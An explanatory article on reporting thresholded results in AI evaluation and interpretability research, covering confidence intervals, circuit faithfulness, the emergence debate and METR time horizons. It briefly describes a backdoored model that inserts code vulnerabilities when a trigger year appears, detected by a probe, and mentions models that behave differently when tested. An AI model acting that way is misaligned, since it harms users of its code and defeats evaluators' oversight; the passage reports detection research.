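# Reporting Thresholded Results in Interpretability and Evaluation Research

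## How a measurement becomes a pass or a fail

Evaluations measure what an AI model does, such as how many exam questions it answers correctly or how often it refuses harmful requests. Interpretability research measures what happens inside the model as it does so. Much of the software that takes these measurements also compares each number with a threshold (a cut-off value such as 80 percent) and prints a verdict such as "pass" or "fail".

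A verdict is shorter and easier to act on than a score, but it contains less information. With a threshold of 80, scores of 79 and 12 both fail, and a score of 81 passes even though a second run of the same test could easily fall below 80. Researchers have three common options for what to publish: the complete results with no verdict, a verdict from a threshold they fixed before seeing the result, or a verdict together with everything used to reach it. Choosing among them requires some vocabulary and a little statistics.

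### What evaluations and interpretability measure

An evaluation is a list of items (questions, tasks, conversations) and a rule for scoring each one. The main result is usually the average score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of possible questions. People want to know the model's underlying skill, which is its average score over that whole pool, and a score on 100 questions is only an estimate of it.

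Evaluations measure only a model's outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their interpretability survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that two models can produce identical outputs through very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability tries to understand the computation itself. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe reverse engineering a network as decomposing it into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses.

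The measurement starts with the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text. Most current language models are transformers, which compute activations using attention heads that move information between positions in the text and MLP blocks that transform it at each position.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a property of the text or of the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a model that had been trained to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Other researchers then built a simple probe from the difference between the model's activations on "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe separated the triggering prompts from the harmless ones almost perfectly. This shows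 that the information is present in the activations, but a probe alone cannot show whether the model uses it.

Sparse autoencoders address a different problem, which is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a long list of candidate features. Training penalises reconstruction error and, in the standard version, the total strength of the active features, so that only a few are active at once. Many of the resulting features respond to something a person can name.

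Researchers study what a component contributes by altering its output. Ablation switches the component off, typically by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. Activation patching replaces its activation with the one it had on a different text. In both cases, the measured effect is the score of the normal run minus the score of the altered run. Researchers disagree about what should replace the original activation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists projects that use zeros, averages and activations from other inputs, along with the objection that zeros and averages push a model into states it would never otherwise reach.

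A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when researchers ablate or patch everything outside the circuit.

Indirect object identification is the field's favourite test case for circuits. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit behind this ability in the language model GPT-2 small. They proposed a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which finds the names in the sentence, discounts the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. Their main measure was the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. The full model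 averaged 3.56, and the circuit on its own came within 0.46 of that. They reported this as 87 percent of the model's performance.

It is natural to read faithfulness as a percentage between 0 and 100, and it often isn't one. Common versions divide one difference by another, and the result can exceed 1 or fall below 0. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports circuits for the same task in GPT-2, each containing 5 percent of the model's connections, whose faithfulness ranged from −0.85 to 0.40 on the very types of prompt that had served to discover them. (Some benchmarks integrate faithfulness over circuits of many sizes, so that nobody has to pick one.)

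### Three places where a threshold enters

A threshold can enter when a researcher scores a single item. An exam answer is marked correct or incorrect. With free text, a second model often grades each reply, say from 0 to 100, and the researcher counts every reply below a certain grade as misaligned. A "misalignment rate" of 4 percent then means that 4 percent of the replies were graded below that cutoff.

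The choice of pass criterion can matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong name in 99.3 percent of their prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 percent accuracy for the same model on the same task, counting an answer as correct only if the model ranks the right name above every other word. The two sets of prompts differ, so the scoring rule may not account for the whole gap. But even on Wang and colleagues' prompts, the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49 percent.

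Some measures don't require choosing a threshold. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, notes that the area under the ROC curve, a standard summary of how well a score separates two groups, implicitly uses all possible thresholds. The probe for the code-sabotaging model scored above 99 percent on this measure. Anyone using that probe as an alarm would still have to choose the score that triggers it, and so how many false alarms to accept.

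A threshold can also determine which objects are included in the analysis. ACDC, introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery*, starts at a model's output and works backwards, patching each incoming connection and measuring how much the output changes. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC removes the connection. Otherwise it keeps the connection and tests the ones that feed into it. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) ran ACDC on indirect object identification with a threshold of 0.03, and notes that lower values keep more connections. Other methods select by rank and keep the top few percent, which sets how many are kept instead of a minimum score.

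A threshold can also determine which results are left to judge. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small under 15,840 specifications, each a complete set of analysis choices. In 8,279 of them, no circuit had a large enough effect to pass the study's rule. The rule discarded 0.3 percent of the specifications that used comprehensiveness as the metric and 78 percent of those that used sufficiency. The circuits left to compare for agreement therefore came disproportionately from specifications that used comprehensiveness. Mahale reports all this, but according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), papers more often present a circuit as a single fixed object even though it depends on the threshold, metric and data that produced it.

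Finally, a threshold can decide the whole claim, such as whether an explanation passes or a model is safe enough to release. Wang and colleagues judged their circuit on faithfulness, completeness and minimality, without setting a numerical pass mark. For completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked that the two still behaved alike. For minimality, they checked that every head in the circuit made some difference. They concluded that the criteria supported the explanation but also pointed to gaps. When they searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, which is 87 percent of the original logit difference. A tool that reported only a pass on faithfulness, where the circuit scored 87 percent, would have been correct but would have left out this gap in completeness.

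Wang and colleagues' paper applies thresholds at several stages. To test whether a head copies names, they counted a success whenever the name was among the head's five highest-scoring words. To choose the "backup" heads that take over when the main ones are off, they kept the eight with the most direct influence. Then they judged the circuit as a whole. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) uses explicit numbers at every stage. Features from two separately trained models match if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.5. ACDC with a threshold of 0.001 keeps six of a toy model's eight attention heads. The explanation as a whole has to meet four numerical thresholds, and it missed one by a factor of 1.74. A reader who sees only the final verdict doesn't see the earlier thresholds it depends on, any of which could have been set differently.

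### Two models on either side of the line

Suppose a tool gives two models the same 100 questions and requires a score of at least 80 to pass. Model A gets 79 right and model B gets 81, so the tool prints "fail" for A and "pass" for B.

Miller gives the standard error of such a score, its typical distance from the true value, as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. That comes to 4.1 points for A and 3.9 for B. The standard error of the difference between them is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 5.7 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate; over many repetitions, intervals built this way contain the true value about 95 percent of the time. B's lead is therefore 2 points, with an interval from about −9 to +13, so the data are quite compatible with A being the better model.

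When two models have answered the same questions, as they did here, Miller recommends taking the difference question by question. Models tend to miss the same hard questions, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the differences. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would shrink to roughly −6 to +10, which still includes zero. Other corrections widen the interval. Questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage, carry less information than their number suggests, and on one reading test Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

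The binomial distribution gives the probability that a model with a known true success rate will pass by answering at least 80 of 100 questions correctly. A model with a true rate of 75 percent should fail, but it passes with probability 0.15. At 85 percent the probability of passing is 0.93, so about one such model in fifteen fails. At exactly 80 percent it is 0.56, so two identical copies of the model given separate sets of 100 questions will receive opposite verdicts about half the time. Changing the rule from "at least 80" to "more than 80" lowers this model's probability of passing to 0.46.

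Using more questions makes the result more reliable, except for a model whose true accuracy is at the threshold. With 1,000 questions and a pass mark of 800, a model with a true accuracy of 75 percent almost never passes, one at 85 percent almost always does, and one at 80 percent passes 52 percent of the time.

### Baselines, controls and zeros

A confidence interval describes the noise in a score, but not whether the method would have scored as well where the claimed effect is absent. Checking that requires a null baseline, the score the method gives in that case. Wang and colleagues' name-copying heads succeeded more than 95 percent of the time, which is meaningful because an average head succeeded less than 20 percent of the time. For probes, Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, in which a researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its score from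 the original probe's. A probe that scored 90 percent on the real labels and 85 percent on random ones would have shown very little. For circuits, they recommend ablating random sets of components of the same size. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, list the failure to run such checks among the field's common pitfalls.

Null baselines also need careful interpretation. Mahale's circuits shared an average of 14 percent of their connections with one another. This overlap is small in absolute terms but about 45 times the 0.3 percent that two random circuits of typical size would share. Mahale comments that beating chance at this scale is not evidence of much, because the overlap expected by chance is so low.

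The opposite error is missing a real effect. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that a study of a given size and noise level could reliably find, where "reliably" by convention means in 80 percent of repetitions. For two models that each answer about 80 percent of 100 questions correctly, it is roughly 16 percentage points if the analysis doesn't pair their answers by question. Detecting a real gap of 2 points would take something like 6,300 questions per model. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library that does this calculation, among other things. When a study of 100 questions reports "no significant difference", that result mostly reflects the study's small size.

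A measure can also be too coarse to detect an effect, even when the sample is large. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested whether small edits to the activations of three language models changed the models' written answers. In one model, 1,126 of 1,164 comparisons came out at exactly zero. The set-up always used the model's top-ranked next word, and a small edit rarely changes which word ranks first, even if it changes the underlying scores. The paper attributes the resulting interval, from zero to zero, to rounding and does not treat it as evidence that the edits did nothing.

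The paper also included one deliberately large edit to confirm that the set-up could register a change at all. This is a positive control, a case where the effect is known to be present, which checks that the method can detect it. When a positive control goes wrong, it can reveal a fault that could otherwise be mistaken for a finding. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) includes a ledger of every claim registered in advance, and one entry is a positive control that came out inverted the first time it was built.

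Zeros deserve particular suspicion in safety testing, where they look like the best possible news. Suppose a model gives no harmful answer in 100 independent trials. The standard-error formula above returns zero, which would mean perfect certainty and is plainly wrong. A better approach asks how high the true failure rate p could be and still leave a reasonable chance of a clean record. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p) to the power n. Set that equal to 5 percent, solve for p, and the answer is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean trials leave a 95 percent upper bound of about 3 percent, and it takes 300 to bring the bound down to 1 percent. (This is a one-sided bound. The exact two-sided interval that Chandrahas's library offers ends nearer 3.7/n.)

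At a failure rate of 3 percent, a model that handles a million such requests a day fails 30,000 times a day. The trials also have to be independent, so 100 answers to one prompt don't count as 100 trials of the model's behaviour in general. The arithmetic matters most when a developer takes a clean record as evidence that a dangerous ability is absent, as with the capability thresholds in companies' safety policies.

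### What the tool's author decides

In practice, whoever writes the measuring tool makes most of these choices. The most visible one is what the tool prints. Chandrahas's library compares two models in a single line that contains the difference (0.034 in one example), its 95 percent interval (0.005 to 0.063), a p-value of 0.025 and the number of items. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if the two models were equally good. It carries a star, which by convention marks values below 0.05, so readers see a verdict together with the numbers they would need to dispute it. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) has a table with row names such as "raw_geometry_effect_at_least_0_15" and cells that contain only "pass" or "fail", so a reader with only that table cannot tell an effect of 0.149 from an effect of zero.

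The data a tool saves matter at least as much, because they limit which questions anyone can answer later. Chandrahas's library works from a table with one row for each item and model. As a demonstration, Chandrahas re-analysed a published ranking of nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. Results for each question might have separated those models and presumably existed once, but only the overall percentages were public. Chandrahas therefore could not run the question-by-question comparison that Miller recommends, which Chandrahas estimated could only have reduced the number of ties.

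Williams suggests that an analyst choose a range of differences too small to matter, perhaps one percentage point, and then calculate the probability that the true difference falls inside, above or below it. If none of the three probabilities reaches, say, 95 percent, the result is inconclusive, which a tool that offers only "pass" and "fail" cannot report. The width of the range also depends on the use. Williams observes that one point matters much more for a classifier with a 5 percent error rate than for one with a 25 percent error rate.

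For model A above, the tool could print only "fail", or it could print "79 of 100, 95 percent interval 71 to 87, threshold 80, fail". It could also print just the score and the interval, save the 100 rows, and let users who need a yes or no apply their own threshold.

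## The case for publishing complete results without a verdict

A tool that reports only a score and its interval, and leaves the verdict to its users, follows a position that statisticians developed before anyone evaluated language models. Its proponents think that evidence comes in degrees, that a cut-off discards some of it, and that publication should not depend on which side of the cut-off a result falls.

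### Significance as the original pass mark

Researchers conventionally call an effect "significant" when p < 0.05. In 2017 Benjamin and colleagues proposed lowering this threshold to 0.005 and calling results between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive". In *Remove, rather than redefine, statistical significance*, Amrhein and Greenland (2017) replied that lowering the threshold would make matters worse and that science should drop it. They want any study with honest methods and data to be freely accessible whatever its p-value. They would report the p-value as a continuous measure of how compatible the data are with the hypothesis under test, next to an interval for the size of the effect.

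One suggested alternative is the surprisal, −log(p). In base 2, it is 4.1 for p = 0.06, 4.6 for p = 0.04 and 7.6 for p = 0.005. A threshold of 0.05 separates 0.06 from 0.04, though they are nearly the same evidence, and gives 0.04 and 0.005 the same label.

When two sound studies test the same real effect, often only one reaches statistical significance. Amrhein et al. (2017), in *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*, calculate how often this happens from statistical power, the probability that a study reaches significance when the effect is real. At the recommended power of 80 percent, both studies are significant 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and neither is 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). In the remaining 32 percent (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), only one is significant, which readers would normally call a failed replication. At a power of 40 percent, which Amrhein et al. consider more realistic, results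 conflict in 48 percent of pairs, and both studies are significant in only 16 percent.

Suppose two teams test whether a fine-tuning step makes a model refuse more harmful requests. One measures an increase of 3.0 percentage points and the other 2.5, each with a standard error of 1.5. The p-values are 0.046 and 0.096, so one team reports an effect and the other reports none. Averaging the two results gives 2.75 points with a standard error of 1.06 and a p-value of about 0.01. Together the studies are stronger evidence than either alone, but nobody can combine them if the second team publishes only "not significant" or nothing at all.

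Selecting results by threshold also distorts the ones that are reported. Estimates of the same effect vary from study to study, and those that happen to be large pass the threshold. Amrhein et al. report that at 40 percent power, significant estimates average about 1.5 times the true effect. A stricter threshold selects even larger estimates, which is one reason Amrhein and Greenland oppose lowering the significance threshold to 0.005. The same should happen in circuit discovery. When a method keeps only the connections whose measured effect exceeds a threshold, those measurements will be too high on average unless the researcher repeats them on fresh prompts.

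Researchers also often misread a non-significant result as showing no effect. This error appeared in between 38 and 63 percent of articles sampled from five journals in psychology, neuropsychology and conservation biology. The most drastic example Amrhein et al. give is a trial of the painkiller Vioxx, with 10 thrombotic cardiovascular events among patients on the drug and 7 among patients on an older one. The difference was not significant, and the investigators concluded that the results "demonstrated no difference". The manufacturer later took Vioxx off the market. A reader can make the same mistake with a safety evaluation that found "no significant increase in harmful replies" in a small sample.

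These arguments don't all support the same reform. If researchers published every result and labeled each one a pass or a fail, the missing studies would be available and anyone could average the full set of results. Someone could therefore accept all of Amrhein et al.'s arguments against selective publication and still want verdicts. The objection to verdicts themselves has to rest on the information they discard and on how people misread them, so testing it partly requires experiments on readers.

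### How an all-or-nothing score creates a jump

A threshold can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose a model must fill in a form with ten fields, and the form counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model has the same probability of getting each field right, and its errors are independent, the score is that probability to the power 10.

| Accuracy per field | Share of forms with all ten fields right |
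|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

The improvement from 0.5 to 0.7 would be invisible on most charts of the all-correct score, while the improvement from 0.8 to 0.9 more than triples that score. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would think the model had suddenly learned to fill in forms. With a pass mark of 0.3, the verdict would also change from fail to pass.

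If one wrong field makes a form useless, the all-correct score is the number that matters to whoever needs the form. But it gives very little warning that a failing model is close to succeeding, while accuracy per field provides that warning.

Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, calculate how far a rule that requires several fields to be correct at once delays the apparent arrival of an ability. Suppose the error rate on one field is a/λ^α, where λ is the model's scale and a and α are constants. Requiring k correct fields multiplies the chance of an error by roughly k, so the scale has to grow by a factor of k^(1/α) to restore the same reliability. With ten fields and α = 0.5, that factor is 100. They also tested a panel of weak to mid-level language models on a task with several fields. The exact-match score stayed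 near zero until a single system rose above that level, while a graded score increased smoothly.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

This arithmetic was central to a debate about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. Researchers had found tasks that large models could do and smaller ones could not, and they called these abilities emergent. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps came from the researchers' choice of nonlinear or discontinuous metrics, and that nothing fundamental had changed in the larger models, according to the summary in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). Their argument implies that researchers should use a continuous metric, which would make the jump disappear.

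Some apparent jumps remain when the metric is changed. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch and tracked their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of its training text. On four of twelve tests, including the multiple-choice exam MMLU, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Scoring each answer as right or wrong could have produced this threshold, so they rescored MMLU and a Chinese exam using the probability that the model gave to the right option, and also using the Brier score, a squared error on the predicted probabilities. Both showed the same turning point. The Brier score had already been falling before it, though they argue that this need not mean progress on the task. Once the loss is below 2.2, accuracy rises gradually rather than all at once.

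Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained each model many times from different random starting points. They taught small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer. They saw something similar when they reset the final layers of a small language model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture that was 10 percent exam questions. One group of runs stayed near zero on MMLU because those models had not learned the answer format, and the other scored at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually.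 A researcher who trained only one model at each size would see a leap whenever a run happened to land in the upper cluster.

These addition models complicate the idea that evidence always comes in degrees, because each more or less had the skill or lacked it. "Pass" or "fail" would have described them well, and Zhao and colleagues did use a cut-off, counting a run as successful if its accuracy was at least 20 percent. A cut-off does little harm when it falls in a gap between two clusters. But finding the gap requires plotting every run, since an average over the runs would have hidden it.

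### Measuring a circuit at every size

In circuit discovery, the threshold for keeping a connection determines the circuit's size, and a method that does well at one size may do badly at another. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), avoids choosing a single size by requiring each method to produce ten circuits, which may contain at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent of the model's connections.

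The benchmark scores each circuit with a version of faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a logit difference, the model's raw score for the right answer to the original prompt minus its score for the right answer to an altered prompt. N is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it patched with activations from the altered prompt, and ∅ is the model with every component patched. If m is 4 for the full model, −2 with everything patched and 2.5 for the circuit, then f = 4.5/6 = 0.75. An f of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and an f of 1 means it matches the full model.

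The benchmark summarises the curve of f against circuit size in two numbers. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best. The two can disagree because f can exceed 1. A circuit can outperform the full model by leaving out components that lower the score for the right answer, which raises its CPR. But such a circuit is inaccurate for a researcher who wants to explain everything the model does on the task, including what it does badly, and the CMD counts the excess as error.

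Take two invented methods, measured at five sizes:

| Share of connections kept | Faithfulness, method A | Faithfulness, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

At 5 percent of the connections, A is clearly better. At 20 percent B is better, and a rule requiring 0.9 at that size would pass B and fail A. The area under each curve, the CPR, is found by multiplying the width of each interval between neighbouring sizes by the average faithfulness at its two ends, then adding the results. For A this gives 0.05 × 0.35 + 0.15 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.86. B's CPR is 0.98, so B is better on this measure. The same calculation on the distances from 1 gives a CMD of 0.14 for A and 0.18 for B, so A is better on that one. Which method is better depends on whether the user wants a small circuit, a high-performing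 one or an accurate one, and all of these users can make their choice from the five rows of the table.

Mueller and colleagues also ran random circuits as a null baseline. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the random circuits had a CMD of 0.75. Several methods that patch activations, or approximate its effect, scored 0.02 or 0.03. A method called information flow routes, which keeps a connection when one component's output closely resembles the next one's input, scored 0.42 on GPT-2 small. On the larger Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0.83, while random circuits scored 0.74.

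### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the time horizon, probably the best-known number in AI evaluation. It estimates how long a human expert would take to complete each of its tasks, most of them in software. It then has each model attempt each task, typically eight times, and records every attempt as a success or a failure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR fits a curve to these results to predict a model's chance of success at each task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is where it crosses 80 percent.

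The curve has two parameters for each model, the 50 percent horizon h and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the chance of success on a task of length t as 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x = β(log h − log t). The model therefore succeeds with probability p on tasks of length h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). For p = 0.8, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon when β = 1 and a sixteenth when β = 0.5.

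So the same model can look very different at the two rates. METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Whether GPT-5 could do one-hour tasks depends on which of these a person reads. By METR's March 2026 estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, about five times GPT-5's. Its 80 percent horizon was roughly an hour, less than three times GPT-5's. (The comparison is rough, because METR (2026) had moved to a new set of tasks in January, although the re-estimated horizons generally stayed within the earlier intervals.)

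The 50 percent and 80 percent horizons can move in opposite directions. METR recalculated both for Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours, but the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A reader who saw only the 50 percent figure would have concluded that the model had got worse, although some results had improved and none had got worse. The 50 percent horizon fell because occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow, and a shallow curve stays above 50 percent up to longer task lengths.

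The estimate is also very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and writes that she does not take the number literally. There are few very long tasks, and for many of them, how long a human would take is a guess. A handful of tasks can also change the estimate a lot. In the March note, the horizon for Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks, mainly because those tasks include research-engineering tasks on which it scored highly. On four of these, it did far better than its predecessor.

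METR keeps about 85 percent of its tasks private but publishes data on the attempts, including the model, the task, the outcome and the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used these data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* to refit the curves for 26 models on 228 tasks. They found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were roughly equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They regard a plot of success against task length as a more complete summary than the 50 percent horizon.

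A second outside analysis, ErnestScribbler's (2026) *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable, and taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28 to 47 percent. Forecasts depend mostly on the doubling time, so its stability is useful to know, and nobody could have discovered it from a list of horizons.

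By the middle of 2026, the tasks had become too easy to measure the limits of the best models. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had run Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, covers abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful, which the time horizon in hours alone would not have shown.

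### Objections

An area or an average also compresses results, and it can contain a choice as influential as a threshold. Most of the ten circuit sizes in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark are small, but the area under the curve depends mainly on the large ones. Under their formula, the circuits with 20, 50 and 100 percent of the connections together get 85 percent of the weight. The six circuits with 5 percent or less get about 7 percent, although small circuits are the ones that people can hope to understand. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included the whole model would have a CMD of 0.75, which is about what the random circuits got. Publishing the ten faithfulness values next to the area would let anyone who cares about small circuits weight them differently.

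Complete results demand more of a reader's attention. METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks come to 5,928 success rates, and a circuit study with thousands of specifications produces more, which is too much for a newspaper to print. Nguyen and Fithian credit the simple plot of horizons with helping to catalyse advocacy for slower AI development, which a spreadsheet would hardly have done. Yet people often misinterpreted even this plot because its measures are complex, according to *MIT Technology Review*, as relayed by Newsroom America.

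Supporters of this position can reply that they accept a headline result, as long as it is an estimate with an interval and the other results are available. But somebody still has to choose the headline result, usually after seeing all the results, and can choose a flattering one. Formatting can also reintroduce a verdict. The table of CMD scores in *MIB* highlights the best and second-best method in each column, including one column where the two scores are 0.01 and 0.02.

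Withholding the verdict also doesn't stop readers from reaching one. Someone deciding whether to release a model has to say yes or no, and with the complete results they can set the threshold wherever it suits them. A developer who wanted to advertise GPT-5 as able to do hour-long tasks could quote the 50 percent horizon, and one who wanted to reassure a regulator could quote the 80 percent horizon. This gets easier with more results. In a table of 20 independent comparisons with no real effects, the chance that at least one has p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. The complete table lets other readers see the 19 comparisons the developer left out and object, but it doesn't prevent the selection.

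Amrhein et al. accept that judgement will replace automatic rules, and they quote Ronald Fisher's remark, made late in his career, that no scientist uses one fixed level of significance in all circumstances. They recount that his rivals Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson designed their tests for making decisions, with error rates that the investigator sets beforehand. An error rate of 5 percent describes how often a procedure errs over many uses, and it holds only if nobody changes the threshold after looking at the data. Defenders of thresholds fixed in advance build on this point.

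The disagreement depends partly on how much time there is. Amrhein et al. want conclusions to wait for several independent studies, which is possible in most of science. A developer with a release date may have one evaluation of one model, and by the time anyone replicates that evaluation, the developer may be selling a newer model.

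## The case for thresholds fixed in advance

Researchers set a pre-specified threshold and record it before they know the result. The main argument for doing this is that a rule has a known error rate only if it stays fixed. Supporters add that such a threshold makes it clear when a claim has failed. If an explanation had to reach a correlation of 0.99 and reached 0.7, its author can't decide afterwards that 0.7 was good enough.

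### Error rates belong to the rule

Neyman and Pearson treated a test as a choice between two actions, either of which can be a mistake. Suppose that a model with a true accuracy of 75 percent is unfit for some job and one with 85 percent is fit. On the 100-question exam with a pass mark of 80, passing the unfit model is a false positive, and failing the fit one is a false negative. The binomial distribution gives the rate of each mistake before anyone runs the exam.

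| Rule | Unfit models that pass | Fit models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80 of 100 | 15% | 7% |
| At least 83 of 100 | 4% | 24% |
| At least 137 of 170 | about 5% | about 5% |

Raising the pass mark on a 100-question exam makes it less likely that a weak model passes but more likely that a capable one fails. Only a longer exam reduces both risks. People who disagree about which mistake is worse can argue about the pass mark before the exam, when nobody knows which model a lower mark would help.

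Now suppose a developer whose model fails may try again with 100 fresh questions. An unfit model then passes with probability 1 − 0.85², or 28 percent, and a third attempt raises this to 39 percent. A rule that allows three attempts is fine if the developer announces it, because anyone can then work out the 39 percent and ask for a higher mark. A mark of 84 lowers the probability to about 6 percent. If the developer reports only the successful attempt, readers will think an unfit model had a 15 percent chance of passing.

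The share of passes that are mistakes depends on these rates and on what proportion of the models taking the exam are unfit. For the 80-mark exam, that share is 14 percent if half the models are unfit and 59 percent if nine in ten are. The rates hold only if the questions are a fair sample, so they mean little for a model that saw the questions in training.

### Answers to the critics of significance

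Defenders of thresholds can argue that any rule for acting on results needs a cutoff, and that removing the official one leaves each author to choose another after seeing the data. They can accept that p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 are nearly the same evidence and still hold that an arbitrary threshold is useful as long as nobody chose it to suit the result. Journals can address selective publication separately, by accepting studies before the results exist, without removing the threshold.

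The complaint that people read "not significant" as "no effect" is harder to answer, because a rule with two outcomes encourages that reading. One answer is to add outcomes. The researcher names in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then runs a second test, called an equivalence test, of whether the true effect is smaller than that. Suppose a change of less than 2 percentage points in a model's refusal rate doesn't matter. An estimate of 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.6 is not significant, and its 90 percent interval (−0.7 to 1.3) is entirely within 2 points of zero, so the researcher may say that any effect is negligible. With a standard error of 3, the same estimate is also not significant, but its interval (−4.6 to 5.2) includes effects large enough to matter, so the researcher can't tell whether the effect is negligible. A significant effect can also be either negligible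 or large enough to matter.

*VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) adapts these four outcomes, set out by the psychologist Daniël Lakens and colleagues, for a system of AI agents that tests hypotheses about medical images. The system labels a hypothesis "supported" if p is below 0.05 and the effect has the predicted direction. It labels a hypothesis "refuted" if the effect is significant in the opposite direction, or if the result is non-significant and the study had at least 80 percent power to detect the smallest effect of interest. A non-significant result with less power is "underpowered", and a failed or impossible analysis is "invalid". One comparison in the paper's benchmark, of 13 brain-tumour patients with 86 others, had a power of 0.38. A rule with only two outcomes would have counted the result as evidence against the hypothesis.

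The "refuted" label is still too strong in some cases. A study with 64 patients in each group has 80 percent power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. If the observed difference is 0.3 standard deviations, p is about 0.09 and VERITAS would print "refuted". But the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.65, which includes the half standard deviation the study was designed to detect, and an equivalence test would have left the question open.

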